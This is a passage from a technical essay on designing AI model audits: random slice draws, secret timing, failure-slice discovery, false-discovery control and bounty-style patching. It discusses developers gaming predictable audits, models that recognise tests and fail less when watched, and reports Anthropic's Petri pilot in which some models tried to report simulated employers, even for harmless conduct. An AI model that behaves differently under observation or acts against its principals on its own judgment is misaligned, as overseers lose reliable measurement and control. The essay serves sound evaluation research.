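since the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 150 cases without a failure, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is therefore about 2%.

The next table assumes 40 slices, four of them neglected, and a total budget of 1,200 items. It also assumes that the model fails on 2% of items in the neglected slices and on none in the others.

| Slices drawn | Items per slice | Chance of drawing a neglected slice | Chance of seeing a failure | Upper bound for a slice with no failures |
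|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 36% | 35% | 1% |
| 8 | 150 | 61% | 59% | 2% |
| 12 | 100 | 78% | 71% | 3% |
| 20 | 60 | 95% | 83% | 5% |
| 40 | 30 | 100% | 91% | 10% |

If even one failure is unacceptable, as with instructions for making a weapon, spreading the items across many slices gives the best chance of finding a problem. But a clean result is then weak evidence about any single slice, because a slice that passes all 30 of its items could still have a failure rate of almost 10%.

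Testing many slices with few items each works worse when good models also make mistakes. With a pass mark of 80%, a model whose true accuracy is 85% fails about 15% of slices when each has 30 items and about 4% when each has 150. Testing all 40 slices would produce about six false alarms a round, while testing eight would produce about one every three rounds. A compromise is to screen every slice with 20 items, which uses 800 of the 1,200, and then use the other 400 to retest the slices that look worst with fresh items.

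The developer shouldn't control the number of items. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulate a company that reports its own results to an auditor, who allows for sampling error. If the company reports a rate of 50% based on 1,000 cases, the auditor tolerates a discrepancy of up to 3.1 points. With 100 cases the tolerance is 9.8 points, so a five-point exaggeration passes even if the auditor checks every report. One of their remedies is to flag any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases.

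### Evidence from inspections outside AI

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites measure particle pollution on only one day in six and publishes the calendar before the year begins. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Near 1,193 of these sites, pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. There was no such gap near sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where a one-in-six-day site closed.

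The average is small because most places had little reason to game the schedule most of the time. The gap was over 7% when a county's particle pollution in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and there was no gap when pollution had been far below it. Local governments may have helped coordinate the response, since they were 10% more likely to issue public air quality warnings on monitored days.

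The study shows that people exploit a predictable schedule, but it doesn't test a random one. Zou sees practical problems with randomisation, because the filters need a lot of manual work and local governments that learn the dates early might pass them on. More frequent monitoring is an alternative. At sites that followed a published one-in-three-day schedule, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant.

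*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) directly compares predictable and unpredictable inspections. Chile bans the sale of hake every September, when the fish reproduces. The experiment covered 106 circuits, groups of vendors who move together between street markets. In 83 of them, inspectors looked for illegal hake and could fine sellers $200, about two weeks' earnings. The researchers randomly assigned 39 of these circuits to a predictable inspection schedule and 44 to an unpredictable one. They measured the results by sending people posing as shoppers to ask for hake.

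Unpredictable inspections made stalls 19 percentage points less likely to sell hake than stalls in circuits with no inspections. Predictable inspections made them 6 points less likely, which could be chance. The difference between the two is statistically significant (p = 0.036). Vendors also sold more hake at the markets inspectors didn't visit, but this comparison is weaker because the inspectors chose which markets to visit within each circuit.

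More frequent inspections didn't help. Weekly visits reduced sales by 16 points and twice-weekly visits by 7, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak attribute this to vendors learning from each visit how to avoid a fine. Vendors hid hake in coolers, or put it on ice and claimed to have bought it before the ban. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits used one of these tricks, which lowered $d$ in the deterrence condition.

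An AI developer can learn from audits in the same way if every round uses the same question formats and scoring model. An evaluator who audits more often should therefore vary both. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model also supports shortening the list when the threat is weak. If inspectors can't visit two markets often enough to deter sales in both, concentrating on one works better in the long run.

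Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested a much larger increase in $q$ in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples from the roads, estimated what each road had cost, and compared this with the village's accounts.

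In villages without the audit treatment, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected an audit with certainty (p = 0.058). Including side projects such as culverts, the figures were 29.1% and 19.9% (p = 0.034). Villages that auditors visited only after construction improved as much as those they had already visited, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the corrections auditors demanded. This is evidence that a higher chance of an audit reduces cheating, but the experiment didn't test a 20% chance or compare random audits with predictable ones.

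### When a random draw saves anything in AI

Unlike a fish inspector, who can't visit every market at once, an evaluator can often run a model on every slice. If 40 slices have 150 questions each and automatic scoring costs two cents a question, a full test costs $120. Saving $96 by drawing only eight slices isn't worth leaving the other 32 untested.

The calculation changes when people do the work. If experts grade the same answers at $20 each, testing all 40 slices costs $120,000 and testing eight costs $24,000. Testing fewer slices also saves time in expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to provoke dangerous behaviour. At two days per slice, the full list takes 80 days of specialist time and a draw of eight takes 16. Long agent tasks, where a model works for hours with software tools, can also be too expensive to run on every slice.

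Drawing slices at random also uses up fewer secret items, which matters most when the developer can log them and each can be used only once. Testing eight slices a round instead of 40 makes the stock of items last five times as long.

If the evaluator holds a frozen copy of the model, the developer can't change it after learning which slices were drawn. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, its behaviour can change between tests. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) mentions a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. For such systems, the evaluator should randomise when it tests as well as what it tests. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes re-auditing AI agents at random times so that they can't prepare for an audit.

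The timing has to be secret as well as random. In one of Burnat and Davidson's simulations, the auditor picks four of 12 reporting rounds at random but announces them in advance. The company reports honestly in those four and adds five points in the other eight, so the auditor sees no discrepancy. When the auditor publishes the method of drawing but not the dates, the company can't time its exaggerations this way. The simulation isn't based on the behaviour of real companies and doesn't show how often they would use this loophole.

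*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) goes further and draws the audit sample from real use. Before the system receives its first request, the auditor randomly selects which requests to examine and publishes a cryptographic commitment to the selection. The commitment hides the selection from the company and prevents the auditor from changing it later. Afterwards, the auditor reveals the selection and judges how the system handled those requests.

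Sampling from real requests also addresses the problem of models that recognise tests, provided that neither the system nor the company can learn which requests the auditor chose. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time in real use, recognises half of the cases in a separate test, and fails 80% less often on those. The separate test would measure a failure rate of only 6%, while a random sample of real requests would measure about 10%.

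A plain random sample would include few cases from small slices. An evaluator could instead draw the slices first and then sample requests from each, although this requires access to records of real use.

These proposals randomise times or individual cases, but none chooses categories at random. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, recommends private test sets and a promise from companies not to keep the test inputs or train on them. The case for drawing categories at random therefore rests on the arithmetic and on studies of vendors, villages and polluters. An evaluator could test the idea on AI developers by telling some which slices will be tested and others only the odds of each slice being drawn, then comparing how many slices each group fixes.

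### How a random audit fails

Even when an audit is certain to happen, a weak penalty can make it ineffective. In Olken's audited villages, almost a fifth of the road spending was still missing. Auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but the problems were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts, and prosecutions were rare. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years. Olken estimates that missing spending would fall to about 6% in those villages. If the only consequence of failing an AI audit is a sentence in a technical report, a better way of drawing slices won't make much difference.

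A random draw also can't find a failure that isn't on the list, so finding those failures requires a separate search. Olken's auditors inspected the accounts and the construction work, but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head became 14 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of village officials 8 points more likely. Officials may have replaced theft with favours to their families, or they may have hired relatives because they trusted them to do good work. Olken favours the first explanation but calls the evidence suggestive.

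User complaints may reveal some of those failures, but audits can discourage users from complaining. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) build on Olken's experiment. They found that encouraging villagers to monitor the project substantially reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but had no effect where there was one. An evaluator should therefore keep collecting user complaints after starting a random audit.

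The developer may also influence which results the evaluator gets. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for shutdowns that coincided with air quality alerts. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on alert days. An AI developer could similarly report an outage when the evaluator starts testing an awkward slice. The rules should specify in advance that an unavailable slice counts as failed unless the developer makes the same version of the model available by a fixed date.

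To prevent either side from steering the draw, the evaluator can do the following:

1. Publish the slices, the odds, and the rule for turning random numbers into a selection.
2. Obtain the final model, or a cryptographic hash of its files if the developer won't hand it over.
3. Choose a long random number, keep it secret and publish its hash.
4. Wait for a public lottery on a date named in advance, and combine its result with the secret number to select the slices.
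5. Reveal the secret number after the test, so that anyone can check the selection.

The evaluator fixes its number before the lottery, so it can't choose convenient slices. The developer can't work out the selection from the lottery result alone.

Unlimited retests undo the protection that random draws provide. A company with four neglected slices has a 39% chance of passing a draw of eight. If it can request a new draw after each failure, its chance of passing at least once in five attempts is 92%, even if it repairs nothing. A retest should include every slice the company has failed and a fresh draw from the rest, and the evaluator should publish the number of attempts. Burnat and Davidson also simulate an auditor who checks every later round after finding a large discrepancy. But a company that knows the initial schedule can avoid triggering these extra checks by reporting honestly on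 those dates.

Companies still need a way to contest mistakes. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends letting them correct factual errors and respond to draft findings before the auditor reaches a final conclusion. If a company shows that an answer key was wrong, the evaluator should rescore the same slice rather than draw a new one.

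## Searching for slices nobody has defined

Sealed slices, random draws and crossed attributes all depend on somebody having thought of the category first. Slice discovery is the search for categories nobody has thought of. An evaluator can sort a model's past failures to see what they have in common, or generate new cases to try to provoke unfamiliar ones. Both methods produce many false leads, so the evaluator also has to test each suspected slice on cases that weren't used to find it.

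### Searching a table of attributes

The search is simplest when every case comes with recorded attributes. Slice Finder, which Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, describe, tries combinations of attribute values level by level:

1. Take every slice defined by one condition, such as "language = Swahili", and compare the model's average loss there with its loss on all other cases.
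2. Keep the slices where the gap is large enough to matter.
3. Test those for statistical significance, starting with the largest slices, and report the ones that pass.
4. Add a second condition to every slice that was not reported, and repeat until there are enough results.

Step 2 uses the effect size, which measures the gap relative to the usual spread of losses. If $S$ is the slice, $S'$ is everything else, $\psi$ is the average loss and $\sigma^2$ is its variance across cases, then

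$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{\psi(S)-\psi(S')}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_{S'}^2}}.$$

By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

In the earlier constructed test of two languages and two topics, each language and each topic had a 20% error rate, so Slice Finder would report nothing at the first level. At the second level, it would compare the 40% error rate on Swahili farming questions with the 13% rate on the rest. The effect size is 0.63 and the gap is five times its standard error, so the search would report the slice even if nobody had suspected it.

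Slice Finder never subdivides a slice it has already reported. If mixed-language questions make Swahili fail as a whole, it reports Swahili without isolating those questions. Chung and colleagues chose this rule because large, simple slices are easier to understand and affect more cases. An evaluator should still check whether the boundary of each reported slice matches where the failures occur.

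Slice Finder used census records of about 30,000 people to examine a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The largest slice it found was 14,065 married people (effect size 0.58). Another was 94 people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103 (effect size 0.87). A developer can use the first slice to decide where to look, but the second may only be a quirk of the records. Grouping similar people without regard to the model's errors worked badly, with average effect sizes near zero.

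The same search can look for displaced failures. Chung and colleagues point out that if the loss is defined as the new model's loss minus the old model's, the search returns the slices that a repair made worse. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar aim in *CASPER* for AI agents that fix software bugs. They group test cases by how the agent behaved on them, for example how it moved between reading code and editing it. After a change to the system, they rerun a few cases from each group and rank the groups by how likely each is to have got worse. Their ranking beat a random order, but it requires the agent's logs, which an outside evaluator may not have.

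### Searching photographs

Photographs don't come with a table of attributes. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes up for this in three steps. First, a model called CLIP, trained on images with captions, turns each photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar pictures have similar numbers. Domino then groups photographs that are alike in content, correct label and prediction all at once, by choosing the clusters $S_j$ that maximise

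$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of photograph $i$, $y_i$ is its correct label and $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction. When $\gamma$ is zero, the clustering depends only on content, and a misclassified duck in a field may be grouped with all the other photographs of fields. A higher $\gamma$ groups together the waterbirds that the model misclassified as landbirds. Finally, CLIP can embed text as well as images, so Domino describes each cluster with the phrase whose embedding is closest to it. In the original tests, Domino recovered 36% of 1,235 known slices.

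The description comes from CLIP, not from the model under examination, so it can be wrong about why the model failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cluster of misclassified women's faces, for which Domino's explanation was "man". CB-SLICE works on concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then work out the answer from those predictions alone. It finds the concepts that most influenced the wrong answers, clusters the failed cases by those concepts, and describes each cluster by the concepts its cases share.

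On Waterbirds, this search found a new failure that seems much narrower than the standard slice of landbirds over water. One cluster contained landbirds that the model had called waterbirds. These errors seem to require both a water background and a wrong prediction of "medium size". The model classified about 80% of landbirds over water correctly, so the background alone was usually not enough. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds, so the size prediction also pointed to the wrong class.

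Researchers usually score discovery methods by Precision@10. For each known slice, they take the discovered cluster that matches it best and calculate the share of that cluster's ten most typical cases that belong to the slice. CB-SLICE scored between 0.78 and 1.00 on four datasets, and Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.86 on the same models. Because the measure uses only the best match for each known slice, a method can also produce dozens of meaningless clusters without lowering its score.

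CB-SLICE needs a concept bottleneck model and reliable concept labels, such as the 112 bird features used for Waterbirds. An evaluator who is given somebody else's language model has neither. The method can't attribute a failure to a concept that is missing from its list. It also uses only failed cases, so it can't measure how often the model succeeds on similar ones.

### Writing the hypothesis first

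Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reverse the order by proposing hypotheses first and then testing them. They study models that locate objects in photographs, where a failure often depends on how objects relate to each other. A language model lists conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", and captions of the test images supply more. A second model scores how well each object fits each condition. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more common as the fit gets closer. "Very distant cars" sounded plausible but failed this test.

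On a benchmark of 21 known kinds of failure, GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73. HiBug2, which tags objects and searches for combinations of tags, had 0.63. The difference in the number of suggestions matters more to anyone who has to read them. GH-ESD produced 102 hypotheses, of which 74% were related to a known slice, and HiBug2 produced 3,666, of which 36% were. (Another language model judged what counted as related.)

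The benchmark is cleaner than a real evaluation. Labelling the known failures took 1,500 person-hours, and every model error outside them was then replaced with the correct answer. In a real test, those errors would be the main source of false leads.

### From one failure to a slice

Red-teamers start without a dataset of failures. A red-teamer who speaks Swahili or knows how nurses write can try things that no list of attributes contains. But a red team usually reports a few alarming answers and no failure rate, and somebody then has to work out which features of the prompt mattered.

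*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-5 was asked whether London or Montreal is further north and wrongly answered Montreal. Perhaps the model treats colder places as further north. It also said that somebody moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, an error that fits this explanation. Two answers don't establish a slice, but an evaluator can test the suggested rule on 200 pairs of cities.

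Their method speeds up the step from finding one failure to finding many like it. An algorithm picks the case it is least sure how to classify, a person decides whether it fits the suspected slice, and the algorithm updates its estimate of what belongs there. They tested it on online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language, representing each comment by the internal activity of Llama 3.1, an open model. For the slice of comments that readers had marked "disagree", 250 labels out of a possible 12,504 were enough to identify members with 85.8% accuracy. Slices with a distinctive vocabulary, such as comments about women or about Christians, were easy to learn from a few hundred labels, but accuracy on some slices based on readers' reactions had barely improved after nearly 1,000.

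An accuracy of 85.8% may be less impressive than it sounds, because if only a fifth of the comments belonged to a slice, answering "no" every time would be 80% accurate. People had also defined all of these slices beforehand, so the experiment shows that the method can find more examples of a pattern somebody has begun to notice, but doesn't test whether it can find patterns nobody has noticed.

### Generating the test cases

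An evaluator of generative models can make up new prompts indefinitely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this systematically for text-to-image models in *Failure Atlas*. Their search combined 758 things, such as "table", with up to two of 437 attributes, such as "wooden". For each prompt, the image model drew 25 pictures, and a second model judged whether they showed what the prompt asked for. If fewer than 80% did, the prompt counted as an error slice.

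There were about 7.4 million possible prompts, so the search skipped every longer version of a prompt that had already failed. If a model can't draw a dog, it presumably can't draw a jumping dog either. This assumption is occasionally wrong, since "a red strawberry" may be easier than "a strawberry". The search also learned to predict which prompts would fail and tried those first, so it found failures roughly twice as fast.

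It found 247,430 error slices in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, after testing 439,467 prompts with about 11 million pictures. More than half of the prompts failed, so the list is more a general description of the model's abilities than a set of surprising failures. Some entries are still informative. SDXL Turbo, a later model, drew wood without a table when given the prompt "wooden table".

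The automatic judge agreed with people on 96% of the objects but only about 85% of the attributes, so some of these failures are probably the judge's mistakes. Others are due to chance. If each picture either passes or fails, a prompt with a true success rate of 85% will score below 80% in about one of every six batches of 25 pictures. For an image generator, at least, producing fresh cases takes only more computing time.

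A fixed vocabulary won't find failures that develop over a long conversation. Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, uses an AI auditor to look for them. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. The auditor then plays the users, simulates the tools that the model under test can call, and adapts to what the model does. A judge model scores each transcript for many kinds of misbehaviour, so the researcher can read the worst transcripts first.

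In Anthropic's pilot, with 14 models and 111 starting instructions, several models tried to report their simulated employers for wrongdoing. On closer inspection, the researchers found that models sometimes did this even when the conduct was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. A list of hazards written in advance would probably have included helping with wrongdoing, but not reporting harmless conduct.

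Petri covers many behaviours but gives a poor estimate of how common each one is, because its auditor steers towards problematic behaviour. Bloom, which Anthropic released that December, takes one named behaviour, generates many scenarios that might bring it out, and estimates how often and how severely it occurs. An evaluator can use Petri to find a candidate behaviour and Bloom to measure it. The measured rate applies only to the generated scenarios, which may be more likely to produce the behaviour than anything real users do.

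Real conversations avoid that problem. Clio, an Anthropic tool from 2024, has a language model summarise conversations, groups the summaries by topic and describes each group, so that analysts can see patterns without reading individual chats. Comparing the groups with the output of Anthropic's safety filters showed that the filters were wrongly flagging harmless topics, including the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. But usage data can't reveal failures that users haven't met yet, and it may miss others because people who get useless answers in a language such as Yoruba may stop using it to ask questions.

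### How many discoveries are luck

A search that tries enough slices will find bad ones even when there are none. Suppose a model gets 10% of all cases wrong, and an evaluator checks 1,000 arbitrary slices of 50 cases each. The average slice will have five errors. The chance that a given slice has 11 or more, an error rate of at least 22%, is

$$\Pr[X \ge 11] = \sum_{x=11}^{50}\binom{50}{x}\,0.1^{x}\,0.9^{50-x} \approx 0.0094,$$

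so about nine of the 1,000 will look at least twice as bad as they are. If the slices overlap, the average is still nine, but the false alarms tend to come in families, which makes them look as if they support each other.

Now suppose ten of the 1,000 slices are bad, with a true error rate of 22%. The evaluator flags every slice with 11 or more errors, then collects 200 fresh cases for each flagged slice and keeps the slices with at least 32 errors (16%) in those fresh cases. The table gives the average number of slices left at each stage.

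| | Ordinary slices (10% wrong) | Bad slices (22% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 990 | 10 |
| Flagged on the first 50 cases | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| Confirmed on 200 fresh cases | 0.05 | 5.5 |

Most of the slices flagged in the first stage are false alarms, and the second stage rules out almost all of those. Confirming 15 candidates takes about 3,000 fresh cases, whereas testing every slice that thoroughly would take 200,000. The second stage can't find the four or five bad slices that the first one missed, so the first threshold should be lenient if fresh cases are easy to get.

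An evaluator who can't get fresh cases can set a stricter threshold instead. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the $L$ candidates by p-value, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$th smallest p-value is at most $qr/L$, and keeps the $r$ candidates with the smallest p-values. This aims to keep the average share of false discoveries at or below $q$. In the constructed example, with $q$ at 10%, it would typically keep no more than one or two of the ten bad slices, because 50 cases are too few to distinguish them from ordinary slices that scored badly by chance.

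In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on three sets of questions and compared its error rates on questions with and without various properties, such as length. To learn how large a gap can arise by chance, they shuffled each property's yes-or-no labels among the questions and measured the gaps again. They kept only the properties whose gaps stood out from the shuffled ones and then reached at least 10 points, in the same direction, on questions set aside at the start.

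On a set of questions about long documents, 20 of 34 properties showed a gap of at least 10 points in the first half of the data. Only one property, with a gap of 36 points, stood out from the shuffled versions, and its gap shrank to 5 points on the held-out questions. The researchers built another set in which some questions needed three lookups instead of one, and there the real pattern easily passed these checks. The model got 65% of the three-lookup questions wrong and 7.5% of the others.

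The held-out check did more to prevent false findings than shuffling the labels did. In simulations with no real patterns, the label-shuffling procedure reported at least one false pattern in up to 23% of audits before the check and up to 8.5% after it. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the standard correction, did so in at most 6.6% of audits before the check and 1.6% after it, so evaluators have little reason to shuffle labels instead.

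In audits of this size, finding no bad slices was weak evidence that none existed. With 115 to 160 questions, the procedure confirmed a real 10-point gap less than 4% of the time. A gap had to be around 36 points in the two larger audits, and 46 in the smallest, to be found in about 80% of simulations. An evaluator who reports that a search found no bad slices should therefore say how large a gap the search could reliably detect.

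### Whether people can use what the search finds

A cluster of failures isn't a slice until someone has examined it and stated a rule that picks out new cases. They may fail to find such a rule even if the cluster is real.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Nari Johnson and colleagues showed 15 people 40 slices from two discovery algorithms and asked them to guess where an image model would fail. The algorithms helped somewhat more than a naive baseline. But different people formed different hypotheses from the same slice, and a description that matched most of the slice's images often didn't pick out images on which the model did badly.

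The second finding concerns conditional probability. In a hypothetical case, a search returns 30 misclassified photographs, and 25 of them show fog. "Fog" describes 83% of the slice, but the evaluator wants to know how often the model fails when there is fog, which the slice doesn't show. If the model gets 92% of all foggy photographs right, fog has little to do with the failure, and the real cause may be something that those 25 share with only a few other foggy scenes.

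The fresh cases should therefore test the rule rather than the cluster. An evaluator can ask three people to write a rule for the same cluster without conferring, collect new cases for each rule, and select the rule with the highest error rate. Before keeping that rule, the evaluator can check it on further cases, because selecting the highest rate favours rules that scored high by chance. If the three people write different rules, the evaluator has more hypotheses to test.

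Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested the algorithms without human participants. They generated artificial images and trained models to have known blind spots, so they could check which ones each algorithm found. Performance depended on how many blind spots a model had and which features defined them. Experiments on real photographs supported these results. A method that works on a model with one large weakness may therefore do much worse on a model with several.

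Tests of the newer methods mostly follow this design. CB-SLICE and GH-ESD were scored against known slices, and Konforti and colleagues relied only on inspecting examples to judge clusters that matched no known slice. The evidence that people draw correct conclusions from discovered slices still comes largely from one study with 15 participants. An evaluator who plans to rely on such a tool could repeat that study with little effort by planting a known failure in a model and seeing whether colleagues can identify it from the tool's output.

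### What a search can't reach

The proof that auditing subgroups is computationally hard rules out a general guarantee, but practical limits usually matter sooner. A search through existing data can't find a failure that the data barely contain. For example, Zhang and colleagues report a Precision@10 of 1.00 for Domino on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues report 0.53 on an ordinary network. Konforti and colleagues drew their search data from the training set, where waterbirds over land are rare, instead of the official validation set, where they are not. This scarcity probably explains part of the gap, though the models and settings also differed.

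The search's results also depend on how it represents the cases. If an embedding puts a question in hurried, misspelt Swahili next to the same question in careful Swahili, no clustering will separate the two, even if the model fails on every misspelt one. FailureAtlas leaves out proper names and scenes with more than one object, so it can't discover that a model confuses two people in the same picture. Repeating the search with a different representation takes little extra work and helps show how much the first one missed.

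Shared blind spots are harder to notice. In GH-ESD, hypotheses a language model suggested from general knowledge scored 0.62 on their own, and those drawn from the images scored 0.21. Most of GH-ESD's success came from failures a language model could guess without looking at the data. A judge can also share the blind spots of the model it grades. If a model gets 40% of Yoruba questions wrong, and a judge from the same model family makes the same mistake on three-quarters of those, the measured error rate will be 10% and Yoruba will look like one of the model's better languages.

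An evaluator can estimate how many failure types remain undiscovered by running two searches that have as little in common as possible, such as a red team of Swahili speakers and an automated audit. Suppose the red team confirms 20 failure types and the audit confirms 15, with 10 on both lists. The red team found two-thirds of what the audit found. If it found the same share of all failure types, there are about 30 in total, and the two searches together have found 25 of them. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, but the estimate leaves out fish that neither net can catch. It also leaves out failures that neither search can detect, so the true number missing is probably more than five.

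## Feeding discovered slices back into training

An evaluator who discovers a slice usually wants the developer to fix the model's failures on it. But once the developer knows the rule that defines the slice, a better score on it can mislead in the same ways as a better score on any published slice. The evaluator can search again, report the new slices and repeat. Whether the evaluator ever runs out of failures to find depends largely on how the developer makes repairs and whether later repairs can undo earlier ones.

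### Paying outsiders for patches

Software companies pay outsiders who report security bugs. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a similar scheme for slices. A participant submits a rule $g$ that picks out a group of cases and a model $h$ that does better on that group than the current model $f$.

Participants in the scheme must submit a rule, which anyone can test on new cases, because they could cherry-pick a handful of wrong answers. They must also submit a better model, because some groups, such as blurry photographs, have high error rates that nobody can reduce.

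The organiser handles each submission in three steps:

1. Use held-out data to estimate the group's share of all cases, $\mu$, and the improvement on it, $\Delta$. Accept the submission if $\mu\Delta$ is large enough.
2. Patch the system so that it uses $h$ for cases in the group and $f$ for all others.
3. Check every group from earlier patches. If an earlier version of the system did clearly better on one of them, send that group's cases back to that version.

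A patch changes nothing outside its group, so it lowers total error by $\mu\Delta$. If the starting error is $\ell_0$ and every patch removes at least $\varepsilon$, the number of patches $T$ satisfies

$$T \le \frac{\ell_0}{\varepsilon}.$$

For example, reducing the error rate by 10 points on a group with 5% of the cases reduces total error by 0.5 points. A system that starts with 12% error can have at most 24 such reductions, because its error can't fall below zero. If the organiser pays $10,000 per point of total error removed, the programme costs at most $120,000.

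The organiser has to estimate $\mu\Delta$, which loosens these figures. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.5 points, the proposed checking procedure may accept patches that remove only 0.25, so the limit becomes 48. The procedure also has to withstand participants who adapt to its verdicts. For $U$ submissions and a failure probability of $\delta$, it needs

$$n \ge \frac{65\,\ln(2U/\delta)}{\varepsilon^{3}}$$

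held-out cases. With 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, that is about 5.5 billion cases. A million submissions would raise the figure only to 9.1 billion, so volume is not the obstacle. Small patches are. If each patch had to remove 5 points of total error, 5.5 million cases would be enough. An organiser with less data can still run the procedure, but has to hope that participants overfit less than the worst case allows.

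Step 3 also protects earlier gains only approximately. The error on a previously patched group can exceed its best earlier level by up to $\varepsilon/\mu$. That is 1 point for a group with half of the cases and 10 points for the group with 5% of them, which is as much as the original improvement.

Convergence here means that nobody can find another patch above the threshold, but many errors may remain. In this example, a group with 0.2% of the cases is too small to qualify, even if every case in it was wrong and a patch fixed them all. An organiser who cares about small groups needs a lower threshold, which requires far more data.

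### What the bounty experiments found

Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the scheme on US census data, with tasks such as predicting employment in New York and income in Oregon. They began with a deliberately crude model and submitted patches for 11 groups defined by race, sex or age. Total error fell, and no group's error rose after they added its patch. The list of patches often needed the repairs in step 3. They used the same held-out data to decide which patches to accept and to calculate the reported error rates, so the rates for small groups may be somewhat too low.

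The protection does not cover groups that nobody has submitted yet. In Oregon, error on the group that combined Native Americans, Native Alaskans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders rose significantly after patches for young and middle-aged people. This is a small case of displacement, which can only happen inside the patched group, where the new model may be better on average but worse for some members.

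The order of submission also mattered. On the New York task, two orders led to almost the same total error, but the error rates for Black people differed by 6.5 points. So even when the process converges, a group's final error rate can depend on which patches come first.

A class trial gives a better idea of how the returns diminish. Eighty-three students in 36 teams looked for patches, without the safeguards against overfitting. One of the most successful teams made 15:

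| Patches | Groups | Total error before | Total error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Men, then women | 27.96% | 16.98% |
| 3 to 15 | Narrower groups, such as estate agents and general office clerks | 16.98% | 16.68% |

The first two patches replaced the original model for everybody, so most of the gain came from a better model rather than from a hidden slice. If each patch had been required to remove at least 0.5 points, the bound would have allowed 55 patches, but only the first two of the 15 would have qualified, and none of the others came close. Teams that combined their own judgement with automated search did better than those that relied on algorithms alone.

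Two of the scheme's stated limits matter most to an evaluator. It can find and fix only failures that appear in the distribution the data came from, so it can't help a group that the data misrepresent. It also can't fix a failure caused by missing information. If a medical model's inputs don't include disease severity, a patch based on those inputs can't supply it. A group whose error stays high after many people have tried to patch it is a good candidate for new data collection.

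### Adding failures to the training data

The more familiar way to use discovered failures is to add them to the training data and retrain the whole model. Repeating this with each new model's failures produces what researchers call a dynamic benchmark. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealised version in which people find all of the current model's errors. Each new model trains on the original data plus the errors from every round so far, and the final answer is a majority vote of all the models.

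If training were perfect, no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake, and a vote of three models would always be right. Now suppose that training leaves an error rate of up to $\varepsilon$ on whatever data it receives, and that the original data match real use. Three rounds still help a great deal:

- Model 1 is wrong on at most $\varepsilon$ of the cases.
- Model 2 trains on equal parts of the original data and model 1's errors. It can be wrong on at most $2\varepsilon$ of either part, so both models are wrong on at most $\varepsilon \times 2\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon^2$ of all cases.
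- Model 3 trains on three equal parts and can be wrong on at most $3\varepsilon$ of each. It shares at most $3\varepsilon^2$ of its errors with model 1 and $6\varepsilon^2$ with model 2.

The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which is at most $11\varepsilon^2$ of the cases. The final error is at most 0.11% when $\varepsilon$ is 1%, and at most 2.75% when $\varepsilon$ is 5%. When $\varepsilon$ is above about 9%, this simple bound does not guarantee an improvement.

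Further rounds may bring no improvement. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some situations an error of at least $\varepsilon^2/8$ remains, however many rounds there are and however the organiser weights the data and votes. This is because a later model can repeat failures that an earlier one had learned to avoid. After 19 rounds of collecting errors, for example, the training set has 20 equal parts, each with 5% of the weight, so a model with a 5% training error could get one entire part wrong.

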